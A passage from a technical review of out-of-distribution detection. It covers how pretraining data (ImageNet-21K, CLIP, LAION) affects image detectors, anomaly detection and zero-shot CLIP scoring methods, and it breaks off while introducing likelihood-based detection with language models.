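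For each model, they plotted the AUROC of maximum softmax probability against accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Among weaker models, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, equally accurate models could differ considerably in how well they detected ImageNet-OOD. AUROC jumped for the best transformers and ConvNeXt models (a modern convolutional design), which had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their accuracy hardly differed from that of nearby models on the plot.

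ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so the models whose detection improved sharply had trained on the outlier classes with labels, and probably on many of the same photographs. This exposure is much closer than in Miyai and colleagues' experiments, where the outliers were held-out pictures. Li and colleagues treat the result as an edge case in which pretraining partly makes up for the classifier's lack of a category for outliers.

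Exposure is a plausible cause of the jump, but ImageNet-21K also has more than 20 times as many classes as ImageNet-1K, so a model pretrained on it has learned to make far more distinctions. Li and colleagues describe the extra variation between accurate models for ImageNet-OOD but not for Textures, which was not a source for ImageNet-21K. That fits the exposure explanation, but telling textures from objects may also require fewer fine distinctions. A better test would use a single set of outlier classes, only some of which appear in ImageNet-21K.

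### Comparing pretraining data on NINCO

NINCO, a hand-cleaned set of 64 classes outside ImageNet-1K, comes close to this. *In or Out?* measures FPR95 for each class and averages the results, so a class with few pictures counts as much as one with many. The table compares four versions of one vision transformer (ViT-B with 384-pixel inputs), all fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

| Earlier pretraining | ID accuracy | Softmax FPR95 | Mahalanobis FPR95 | Nearest-neighbour FPR95 |
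|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 69.5% | 60.0% | 73.6% |
| ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% | 62.7% |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 86.2% | 64.9% | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| CLIP, then ImageNet-12K | 87.0% | 48.8% | 57.7% | 45.0% |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K cut the error of Mahalanobis distance by more than half, to the lowest in the study. CLIP pretraining gave about the same classification accuracy but much weaker detection with softmax and Mahalanobis distance. Nearest-neighbour distance, which worked well on Miyai and colleagues' frozen backbones, did worse than softmax on the ImageNet-21K model.

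Adding a training stage on ImageNet-12K to CLIP lowered the softmax FPR95 by 16 points, while accuracy rose by less than one point. CLIP had probably already seen many of these classes in its web data. If so, the extra stage contributed mainly labels, which would match the advantage of supervised backbones in the previous section. However, the stage also meant more training, which may explain part of the improvement.

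*In or Out?* argues that pretraining helps by making the classifier more accurate, which benefits softmax, and by producing features that separate outliers better. Results from *One Model, Many Behaviors* give a sense of how much the gain in accuracy can contribute. Averaged over its 56 ResNet-50 networks, softmax had an AUROC of 90.7% on ID images the network classified correctly and 67.7% on those it misclassified. The overall AUROC is the average of these two, weighted by accuracy, so if both stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 76% to 86% would raise the overall AUROC only from about 85.2% to 87.5%.

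The second effect is clearest in BiT-m, an older convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Its accuracy is modest (82.3%), and its FPR95 with softmax is unremarkable (67.8%). With ViM, a detector that also uses the network's features, its FPR95 falls to 40.7%. No model trained only on ImageNet-1K got below 53.7% with any detector.

Müller and Hein made a more controlled comparison. Of their 296 transformers, 222 came from a collection that used the same architectures and the same range of training settings for ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K, so differences between the two groups are less likely to come from architecture or training settings. ImageNet-21K again gave the best results by a wide margin.

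They also applied Mahalanobis distance to ImageNet-21K models before any fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. Some of these models had an FPR95 of about 40% on NINCO, lower than any of the CLIP-pretrained or ImageNet-1K-only models achieved with any detector. Much of the useful information was evidently in the features before fine-tuning. But the same untuned models accepted 40% to 90% of simple synthetic images, such as noise, as in-distribution.

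The benefit depended on the fine-tuning settings. For most ImageNet-21K models, the error on synthetic images with Mahalanobis distance fell to around zero at a learning rate of 0.01, but never below 30% at a rate of 0.03. Accuracy on ImageNet-1K was a poor indicator of this difference. Müller and Hein suggest that strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gives the features a helpful structure during pretraining, and that small fine-tuning steps preserve it.

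The two studies differ on how much CLIP pretraining harms detection. Mahalanobis distance commonly accepted over 90% of NINCO images on Müller and Hein's CLIP models, but only 55.7% on the CLIP model in the table above, slightly less than on the transformer with no pretraining. Müller and Hein took their CLIP models from a project that deliberately varied the fine-tuning settings, and these models also used a lower input resolution. In both comparisons, CLIP pretraining helped Mahalanobis distance less than ImageNet-21K pretraining did, but whether it made detection worse than no pretraining depended on the models.

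### Gains on exposed and unexposed classes

NINCO has 64 classes, 55 of which overlap with a class in ImageNet-21K. *In or Out?* reports average results separately for these 55 and the other nine, which allows a direct test of Claim B. If pretraining helps by exposing the backbone to the outliers, it should help mainly on the 55 exposed classes.

The table shows by how many percentage points ImageNet-21K pretraining lowered the average FPR95, calculated from the published averages for models with and without it. A negative number means detection got worse.

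| Architecture | Softmax, exposed | Softmax, unexposed | Mahalanobis, exposed | Mahalanobis, unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (384 pixels) | 18.3 | 13.5 | 33.8 | 24.9 |
| Swin v2-B | 20.9 | 6.1 | −1.8 | 18.8 |
| DeiT3-B (384 pixels) | 6.8 | −2.5 | 9.1 | 16.3 |
| DeiT3-B (224 pixels) | 6.2 | 1.3 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 18.3 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 14.6 | 14.1 | −1.1 | 3.5 |
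| Average | 14.2 | 7.5 | 10.4 | 17.7 |

With Mahalanobis distance, detection of the unexposed classes improved for all six architectures, and in five cases it improved more than detection of the exposed classes. For this detector, the benefit of ImageNet-21K does not depend on having seen the outlier's class. With softmax, detection of the exposed classes improved more for every architecture, and on average by nearly twice as much.

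*In or Out?* concludes that pretraining did not affect the two groups' results in substantially different ways, and it advises care because the groups differ in size and difficulty. With nine unexposed classes, a 45-point change in one would move the average by five points. Those classes are also unexposed only in that ImageNet-21K has no label for them, since it contains many photographs in the same style.

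If the softmax pattern is real, it supports a limited version of Claim B, in which exposure accounts for some of the gain but not all of it. It also counts against Claim A, which predicts that exposure hides outliers from a softmax detector. The models here differ from the ones that failed in Miyai and colleagues' tests in that their pretraining included labels and developers then fine-tuned the whole network instead of fitting a linear probe.

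The evidence is mixed for the last step of Claim B, that benchmarks overstate performance on novel inputs. For the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, Mahalanobis distance accepted 26.8% of exposed outliers and 31.7% of unexposed ones, so a benchmark of only exposed classes would have slightly overstated performance on unexposed ones. For ConvNeXt-B, the figures were 52.6% and 31.0%, so the same benchmark would have greatly understated it.

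Exposure also does not guarantee detection. ImageNet-21K has a class for fur seals, and a transformer trained to recognise its classes labelled 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals correctly and mistook only 6% for sea lions. Yet the best detector in the study, Mahalanobis distance on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, classified 98% of these pictures as in-distribution. This was often because the model mistook them for sea lions, which are an ImageNet-1K class. Pretraining can evidently teach a model to distinguish the two animals, but either fine-tuning had weakened that distinction or Mahalanobis distance gave it too little weight.

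### Anomaly detection with pretrained features

Anomaly detection also tests whether pretrained features help with things pretraining did not cover. The system receives only normal examples and must flag anything else. Before 2020, most leading methods for images learned their features from the normal examples alone, partly because researchers feared that features from another domain would not transfer.

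In *PANDA*, Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, stored its features for the normal images, and scored each new image by the average distance from its features to the nearest stored ones. This simpler baseline outperformed the earlier methods with no further training.

They then adapted the backbone ψ to the normal images with a loss that pulls their features towards a fixed centre c:

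$$L_{\text{compact}} = \sum_{x} \lVert \psi(x) - c \rVert^2$$

The centre, c, is typically the average feature vector of the normal images before adaptation. But the backbone can reduce this loss to zero by mapping every image, including anomalies, to c. Reiss and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. In their example, the anomalies at first moved away from c relative to the normal images, and detection improved. With more training, the anomalies also moved towards c, and the improvement disappeared.

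One remedy is to stop early, after 15 passes through the data in the case of CIFAR-10. Another is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most in pretraining:

$$L = L_{\text{compact}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a pretrained weight, $\theta_i^*$ is its new value, and $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the pretraining loss was to that weight. The penalty keeps the backbone's weights close to their ImageNet values, which is useful only if what the backbone learned on ImageNet helps separate anomalies from normal data.

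On CIFAR-10, the adapted system reached an AUROC of 96.2%, compared with 90.1% for the best earlier method. This test usually treats one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. ImageNet includes many labelled pictures of dogs, trucks and airplanes, so exposure to the anomalous classes during pretraining could explain part of the gain.

That explanation is less convincing for MVTec, a collection of photographs of manufactured goods in which the anomalies are defects. ImageNet has classes for kinds of object but none for defects such as scratches or dents. Reiss and colleagues located the defective pixels with an AUROC of 96.0%, compared with 89.0% for the best earlier method. The seven-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the methods differ in other ways and some earlier ones also used pretrained features. Still, the features were useful for detecting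 anomalies that had no class of their own in pretraining.

### Outlier exposure, the deliberate version

In outlier exposure, the loss term for outliers is lowest when the classifier gives every ID class the same probability. With ten classes, the term is about 4.15 if the classifier gives an outlier a 91% chance of being a cat and a 1% chance of being each other class. If the classifier gives every class 10%, the term is 2.30.

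Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a ResNet-18 trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. Each training step combined 128 ID images with 256 images from the outlier set TIN-597, and the outlier term in the loss had a weight of 0.5. Compared with ordinary training, detection improved on most of the six OOD datasets, which included CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures. It did not improve on the handwritten digits of MNIST, probably because they look so unlike the natural photographs in the other benchmarks.

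The method also lowered the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and lowered it by more than ten points on images of the same classes with a changed appearance. These images came from two other photograph collections and from a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and snow. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training the network to be uncertain about such a wide range of inputs. A developer who needs the classifier to recognise a truck in fog may decide that better detection does not justify this loss.

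A related approach trains the network with a separate class for outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The gains on NINCO's unexposed classes suggest that the benefit of ordinary pretraining is less limited to outliers similar to those in the training data, perhaps because a backbone that learns thousands of classes learns to make many more distinctions than one that learns to recognise cups and skyscrapers.

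PANDA has its own form of outlier exposure, in which the network learns to separate the normal images from an external set that stands in for anomalies. This raised its AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 96.2% to 98.9%, though most of its performance already came from the pretrained features.

### Labels, scale and training recipes

ImageNet-21K differs from the alternatives in its coverage of the test classes, but it is also larger than ImageNet-1K, and its labels distinguish many closely related categories. Either of these other properties could improve detection even if exposure had no effect.

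Scale alone does not seem to be enough. *In or Out?* includes an EfficientNet-B7 trained with the help of JFT-300M, a collection of some 300 million images labelled by another network. Compared with the same architecture trained on ImageNet-1K, this model had higher accuracy (86.8% against 84.9%) and a slightly lower softmax FPR95 on NINCO (63.2% against 66.8%), but its FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance was higher (87.4% against 68.1%). Similarly, CLIP's very large training set did less for Mahalanobis distance than a smaller one with careful labels.

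The training procedure can matter almost as much as the pretraining data. DeiT3-B is a vision transformer of the same type and size as ViT-B but trained differently. Both have a version pretrained on ImageNet-21K with 384-pixel inputs, and DeiT3-B is slightly more accurate. Yet Mahalanobis distance missed 53.9% of NINCO outliers on DeiT3-B, compared with 27.5% on ViT-B. This 26.4-point gap is nearly as large as the 32.5-point improvement that ViT-B gained from pretraining on ImageNet-21K.

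*One Model, Many Behaviors* compares training recipes while holding exposure constant. Its 56 networks are all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, a choice made partly to keep test classes out of training. The networks differ in how developers altered the training images and in whether they used adversarial training, contrastive learning, or newer training schedules.

Average AUROC over 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets rose with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, then declined slightly. The rise may not be due to accuracy alone, because most of the less accurate networks had undergone adversarial training, which also affects the logits. The decline seems to come from techniques such as MixUp and CutMix, which combine two training images into one. These techniques compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD images overlap more.

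The study also found that the type of OOD dataset explains 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of network and detector explains another 21%, more than either the network or the detector does by itself. Without near-OOD datasets, on which every method struggles, the pairing's share rose to 33%. Some detectors, such as ReAct, did best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50 but worse on networks with newer recipes. Others were steadier, such as GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers and lost less than two points on average.

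Researchers who compare two backbones using only one detector can mistake a backbone that happens to suit that detector for an effect of exposure. Müller and Hein partly avoid this problem by using the same range of training recipes for ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K and testing every model with several detectors. But the two datasets also differ in size and number of labelled classes, not only in their coverage of NINCO. Pretraining again without the outlier classes would separate these factors only if researchers kept the recipe the same and replaced the removed images with an equal number of other labelled images.

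## Zero-shot detection with vision-language models

Zero-shot detection uses class names in place of ID images, which changes what the detector needs from pretraining exposure. CLIP must already be able to match the ID names to the right images, and several methods also need it to recognise the outliers.

### From class names to a detection score

The developer puts each ID class name into a template such as "this is a photo of a cat" and passes the sentence through CLIP's text encoder. The resulting vector does the job of one row of weights in a trained classifier. The cosine similarity $s_i(x)$ between this vector and the image's feature vector measures how well image x matches class i. CLIP picks the class with the largest similarity, even if no class fits. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, therefore turned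 the similarities into a detection score, maximum concept matching (MCM):

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \frac{\exp\left(s_{\max}(x)/\tau\right)}{\exp\left(s_1(x)/\tau\right) + \dots + \exp\left(s_K(x)/\tau\right)}$$

Here $s_{\max}(x)$ is the largest of the K similarities, so the score is maximum softmax probability with similarities in place of logits. The temperature τ controls how strongly the softmax exaggerates differences between them.

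Suppose the ID classes are cat, dog and truck, and the detector receives a photograph of a cat (ID) and one of a bicycle (OOD). The similarities below are invented but in a realistic range. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) put CLIP's typical similarity at about 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for mismatched ones.

| Image | cat | dog | truck | MCM, τ = 0.01 | MCM, τ = 1 | MCM, τ = 10 |
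|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.881 | 0.357 | 0.3358 |
| Bicycle | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.987 | 0.345 | 0.3344 |

At τ = 0.01, which is the setting CLIP learns for classification, the bicycle has the higher score. The softmax then depends mostly on the gap between the two best classes, and the cat loses confidence because "dog" is a close second. At τ = 1 the order is correct. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, show that at high temperatures

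$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K\tau}\left(\max_i s_i - \operatorname{mean}_i s_i\right)$$

The score now depends on the gap between the best match and the average. This gap is 0.073 for the cat and 0.033 for the bicycle. Raising τ to 10 brings both scores closer to one third but keeps their order. Ming and colleagues likewise found little difference between τ = 1 and τ = 10 when they used 100 ImageNet classes as ID and iNaturalist as OOD.

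In this example the largest similarity alone would also work, since 0.30 is well above 0.20. With many classes it works less well. On ImageNet-1K, Ming and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 69.08% for the largest similarity and 42.74% for MCM at τ = 1. They also prove that the softmax cannot raise the false-positive rate if τ exceeds

$$T = \frac{\lambda\,(K-1)\,(\lambda_0 + \delta - s_{(2)})}{K\lambda - 1}$$

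Here λ and λ₀ are the thresholds with and without the softmax, and $s_{(2)}$ is an outlier's second-largest similarity. The proof assumes that, once the largest similarity is excluded, $s_{(2)}$ is less than δ above the average of the rest, which means that the outlier matches the remaining ID names about equally well. For the 100-class test, λ = 0.011, λ₀ = 0.26, δ = 0.03 and $s_{(2)}$ = 0.23 give T ≈ 0.65, so τ = 1 qualifies. Because λ changes with τ, the formula is useful only for checking a temperature that has already been chosen.

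Because MCM uses a softmax, adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the score unchanged. MCM therefore does not measure how well the image matches the ID names in absolute terms. De la Jara and colleagues call this absolute match the level, and they call the difference between the best match and the average the sharpness. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the level separates ID from OOD images almost perfectly. Scoring by the largest similarity gave an FPR95 of 2%, compared with 23% for MCM.

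### Giving outliers something to match

MCM compares the bicycle only with "cat", "dog" and "truck". If the list also contained "bicycle", the picture would have a better match, and the detector could measure how much of the softmax probability stays on the ID names:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{s}_j(x)/\tau}}$$

where $\tilde{s}_j$ is the similarity to the j-th extra name. The difficulty is that the developer doesn't know which outliers will arrive.

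*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposes ZOC, which generates names for each image to add to the in-distribution (ID) class names. A text generator trained on captioned photographs from the COCO dataset describes the image from its CLIP features. ZOC then adds the most probable words at each position in the description to the ID names. In the paper's example, the ID classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, and the outlier is a boat. The generator doesn't produce the word "boat", but the image matches other generated words better than it matches the ID names, so ZOC flags it as out-of-distribution.

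ZOC's training must thus produce image features that capture what the picture shows, a generator that turns those features into relevant words, and a text encoder that embeds those words near the picture. If any of these fails, the probability stays on the ID names.

In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary CLIP does not handle negated prompts such as "a photo without a truck". They copied its text encoder and trained the copy, along with learnable "no" prompts, on captioned images. One loss term teaches the model to match a photo of a dog with true but uninformative negations, such as "a photo without a cat", and not with the false "a photo without a dog". Another pushes each caption away from its own negation.

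At test time, one version of CLIPN finds the best ID class for an image, then compares the image with that class's ordinary and negative prompts. If the best class for a picture of a bicycle is "truck", but "no truck" fits better than "truck", CLIPN flags the picture. CLIPN never uses the word "bicycle", so CLIP need not have learned the outlier's name, but its image features must distinguish bicycles from trucks. Because the image encoder stays frozen, those features can come only from CLIP's original pretraining.

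Wang and colleagues report that CLIPN beat seven other methods on ImageNet-1K by at least 2.34 points of AUROC and 11.64 points of FPR95. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, however, could not reproduce the paper's results and left CLIPN out of their comparison.

**Negative labels.** NegLabel, by Jiang and colleagues, uses the same list of negative labels for all images. It takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database, and keeps the 10,000 whose text vectors are farthest from those of the ID names. Each word's distance is the 5th percentile of its distances to the ID names, so a word isn't excluded just because it is close to a few unusual ID names. NegLabel computes the score above within several groups of negative labels and averages the results, which limits the effect of a chance match.

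On ImageNet-1K, Jiang and colleagues report an AUROC of 94.21% and an FPR95 of 25.40%, while Ming and colleagues report 90.77% and 42.74% for MCM with a base-size CLIP.

In a simplified model, a long list helps because the difference in average matches between ID and OOD images grows faster than the standard deviation. Suppose each negative label matches an ID image with probability $p_1$ and an OOD image with probability $p_2$, independently of the other labels, so that the number of matches among M labels follows a binomial distribution. With $p_1$ = 1% and $p_2$ = 1.2%, 1,000 labels give an average of 10 matches for ID images and 12 for OOD images, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of about 3. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 120, a difference of 20, and the standard deviation is about 10.

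This reasoning requires $p_2$ to be larger than $p_1$. If CLIP does not connect an outlier with any of the words, the outlier may match no more of them than an ID image does, in which case a longer list will not help. If the outlier matches fewer words than an ID image does, a longer list makes detection worse.

### An outlier whose concept is missing

In this example, a newly designed delivery robot appears in no pretraining image or caption. Its picture has the same similarities to the three ID names as the bicycle picture does, and the detector accepts an image as ID if at least 95% of its probability is on ID names. The table uses τ = 0.01 and adds one extra name at a time.

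| Outlier | Extra name | Similarity to that name | Share on ID names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | none | – | 100% |
| Bicycle | "bicycle" | 0.30 | below 0.1% |
| Delivery robot | its product name | 0.15 | 99.3% |
| Delivery robot | "robot" | 0.25 | 0.7% |

CLIP's pretraining never paired the robot's product name with a picture, so CLIP assigns the name almost no probability and the detector accepts the robot as in-distribution. The ordinary word "robot" solves the problem if the pretraining data included enough other robots. Pretraining therefore does not need to include the exact class when it covers something close, much as ZOC recognised the boat without its name. The method fails when CLIP associates none of the extra names with the outlier.

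MCM uses no outlier names, so at τ = 1 it gives the robot the same score as the bicycle. In this example, removing exposure harms the methods that use extra names but not MCM. A real change in pretraining would probably also alter the image features and therefore their similarities to the ID names.

Pretraining on more concepts can also cause errors. Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025) found that some of the negative labels were proper nouns or subcategories of ID classes, which led detectors to flag ID images as OOD. If "terrier" were a negative label in a task with the class "dog", a model that recognizes terriers well would move probability from "dog" to "terrier". Their method, *NegRefine*, filters out such labels and adjusts the score for images that match several labels at once.

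### ID classes that CLIP represents poorly

Zero-shot detection can also fail because CLIP learned too little about the ID classes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call this zero-shot shift. In 2025 they tested it with satellite images (PatternNet) and textures, using some classes from each dataset as ID and holding out others as near-OOD. The table compares zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-18 trained on the ID images, with maximum softmax probability as the OOD score for both. The ResNet-18 has 11.7 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as this version of CLIP (ViT-B/16).

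| ID data | Near-OOD data | ID accuracy, CLIP / ResNet-18 | AUROC, CLIP / ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | 67.01% / 69.23% | 75.06% / 77.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 66.50% / 83.30% | 73.99% / 83.16% |
| Textures (23 classes) | held-out textures | 55.76% / 79.46% | 59.63% / 71.53% |
| PatternNet (19 classes) | held-out satellite classes | 70.12% / 99.78% | 72.50% / 94.91% |

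The ResNet-18 has an advantage in every row because it was trained on labelled ID images, and outside ImageNet-1K it also started from ImageNet weights. Its AUROC lead is under three points on ImageNet-1K but more than 22 points on satellite images, so training on ID images matters much more where CLIP is weak.

CLIP's main problem on PatternNet seems to be that the class names do not match its image features well. A linear probe on those features reached an AUROC of 96.32%, slightly better than the ResNet-18, so the features do separate the satellite classes well. Pretraining could produce this result if it included many aerial pictures whose captions rarely named the type of land.

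Model size also matters. With MCM at τ = 1, near-OOD AUROC on PatternNet rose from 71.85% for ViT-B/16 to 81.29% for the larger ViT-L/14. OpenAI trained both models, so detection can improve without a different source of pretraining data.

Negative labels do not reliably fix zero-shot shift. The next table gives AUROC for CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD datasets for each task.

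| ID data | MCM, near / far | NegLabel, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68.90% / 91.33% | 73.15% / 94.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.63% / 79.10% | 70.10% / 66.77% |
| Textures | 61.84% / 86.91% | 55.03% / 90.67% |
| PatternNet | 71.85% / 86.81% | 65.85% / 98.49% |

On satellite images and textures, NegLabel improved far-OOD detection but made near-OOD detection worse. One explanation is that CLIP can match an everyday scene to one of NegLabel's 10,000 words but has trouble naming an unfamiliar kind of satellite image. Another is that NegLabel discards words close to the ID names, which may include the names of near-OOD classes. The second explanation is incomplete, because NegLabel improved near-OOD detection on ImageNet-1K.

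De la Jara and colleagues found similar reversals in a larger audit of seven detectors on 17 ID datasets, published in July 2026. On EuroSAT (satellite images) and Quickdraw (line drawings), even the ID images matched no class name sharply, and MCM was close to chance. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one ID dataset. *SABRE* (2026), a study of how to choose detectors, reports that zero-shot methods can even invert in domains the encoder represents poorly, so that outliers tend to score higher than ID images.

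In the same audit, NegLabel lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points relative to MCM on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points on MNIST. The negative labels it chose for the different tasks overlapped by roughly 90% with those for ImageNet. De la Jara and colleagues blame WordNet's limited coverage. CLIP's pretraining may also contribute to the MNIST result, since CLIP's developers found almost no images similar to MNIST's in their data. This explanation is less convincing for CIFAR-100, whose classes are mostly common animals and objects.

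Both teams combine several sources of evidence. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues average the class probabilities of zero-shot CLIP, a linear probe and a classifier trained on the ID data. With a ResNet-50 as the trained classifier, this ensemble had a near-OOD AUROC of 92.54% on PatternNet and 79.40% on Textures. De la Jara and colleagues accept an image only if its original score, level and sharpness are all typical of ID images, which lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. Both methods lose the main convenience of zero-shot detection because they need ID images, although de la Jara and colleagues' method doesn't need them to be labelled.

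### Comparing CLIP models by training source

If exposure to outliers during pretraining helps detection, models pretrained on different data should differ in detection even when they classify equally well. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*. Some were trained on OpenAI's private dataset and others on parts of LAION ranging from 80 million to two billion pairs. They used ImageNet-1K as the ID data, MCM as the score, and outliers from iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures and ImageNet-O.

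Among models trained on data from the same source, those with higher ID accuracy were also better at detection. But the trend differed between the two sources, and at equal ID accuracy the models trained on OpenAI's data were better at detection on three of the five OOD datasets. Tu and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters more than its quantity. They show the difference between the trends only in plots and don't estimate its size.

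An extended study by the same team, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), covers 84 zero-shot models and finds the same pattern on NINCO. Its averages give a rough estimate of the difference. Each cell below gives accuracy, AUROC and FPR95, with accuracy averaged over ImageNet and several of its variants rather than measured on ID data alone.

| Pretraining data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
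|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59% / 85% / 57% | 72% / 88% / 47% |
| LAION-400M | 61% / 84% / 65% | 68% / 86% / 59% |
| LAION-2B | 64% / 85% / 64% | 72% / 88% / 52% |
| DFN-2B (filtered web data) | 70% / 88% / 52% | 78% / 91% / 39% |

For ViT-L/14, the models trained on OpenAI's data and on LAION-2B had the same accuracy and AUROC, but OpenAI's model had a five-point lower FPR95. For ViT-B/16, OpenAI's model was the least accurate of the four, yet its FPR95 was seven or eight points lower than the LAION models'. The OpenAI figures come from a separate comparison in the study and may not average exactly the same test sets, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

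These results cannot show that exposure caused the difference, because the study did not count how often the outliers or their classes appeared in each dataset. Outsiders could not count them in OpenAI's data, which is private. The sources also differ in how their developers collected and filtered the pairs, and different teams trained the models. Two models with the same average accuracy may still differ in their accuracy on individual ID classes.

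Coverage alone is also an unlikely explanation. LAION-2B is much larger than OpenAI's dataset, but models trained on it had a higher FPR95. Models trained on DFN-2B, which was filtered with a network trained on high-quality data, did better than those trained on LAION-2B, which is about the same size. They were also more accurate, so better general representations could explain the improvement without any change in exposure to the outliers.

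Results also vary among newer types of model. SigLIP, which uses a different contrastive loss, had an average AUROC of 91% and an FPR95 of 40% in its ViT-L/16 version. A large ViTamin model classified more accurately than SigLIP (79% against 75%) but had a worse FPR95 of 49%. BLIP-2 had an AUROC of only 66%. These models differ in both architecture and training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of exposure either. The best detector depends on the model here too. When De la Jara and colleagues changed the vision-language model, the best of five detectors changed in 7 of 13 test settings.

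*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) takes a more direct approach by counting how often concepts appear in four pretraining sets, the largest of them LAION-400M, and comparing these counts with zero-shot performance on 17 classification and two retrieval datasets. It concludes that steady gains in performance require exponentially more examples of a concept. Among CLIP models from one source, the more accurate ones also tend to be better at OOD detection, so rare ID concepts probably make detection harder too.

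There appears to be no similar study of how the frequency of outlier concepts affects detection. Researchers could run one with an open corpus by keeping the ID names fixed, counting how often each outlier class appears in images and captions, and measuring FPR95 for each class. If negative labels depend on exposure as the robot example suggests, NegLabel's advantage over MCM should shrink as the outlier class becomes rarer. Researchers would also have to account for how closely each outlier class resembles the ID classes, because a common outlier may be easy to detect for reasons other than its frequency.

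## Detection with large language models

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a large language model to answer questions about accounts and transfers, and a customer asks whether ibuprofen is safe with alcohol. The model could probably answer, because its pretraining data includes a lot of medical text, but it should decline because the question is outside its task. The question is an exposed OOD input, like the held-out ImageNet photographs in the image experiments.

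### Unseen text and text outside the task

It would be hard to define OOD text as text the model has never seen, because developers often keep the pretraining corpus secret and tests of whether a text was in it are unreliable. Even a newly written question is usually very similar to text already in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

A model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, helps only a little in identifying which texts are out-of-distribution. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for estimating cutoffs, found that models often have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well language models check citations, had to infer some cutoffs. It concludes that the gap between what a model saw in training and what it reliably recalls matters as much as the cutoff. Text from after the cutoff is not necessarily harder for a model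 either, since *Test of Time* (2025) found no drop in accuracy on mathematics and physics questions from that period.

Researchers therefore usually define OOD text by the task or the fine-tuning domain. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, ask whether a request falls within the scope of a particular agent. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe.

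The ibuprofen question is far-OOD because it comes from a different domain. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) also uses banking as an example. If the task covers only transfers, a question about an account balance is near-OOD. This team is different from the one behind the energy score.

### Why raw likelihood misleads

A language model computes the probability of a text x one token at a time. For a text of T tokens,

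$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The simplest detector would flag any text with a low probability, so its results would depend partly on length and phrasing. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so long texts generally have lower probabilities than short ones, whatever their subject. Common phrases have high probabilities in almost any setting.

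Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested raw likelihood with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. Their ID data was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of long posts from online discussion groups. When the OOD data was SST-2, which consists of short extracts from film reviews, the AUROC was 0.8%, so almost every review extract scored as more typical than almost every newsgroup post. On IMDB, whose film reviews are much longer, the AUROC was 75.5%.

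### Deriving the likelihood ratio

If a developer knew the distributions of ID text, $p_{\text{in}}$, and OOD text, $p_{\text{out}}$, the best detector would threshold the ratio $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule detects more OOD inputs while wrongly flagging the same share of ID inputs. A model fine-tuned on banking questions provides an estimate of $p_{\text{in}}$, but $p_{\text{out}}$ is harder to estimate because the developer does not know which outliers will arrive.

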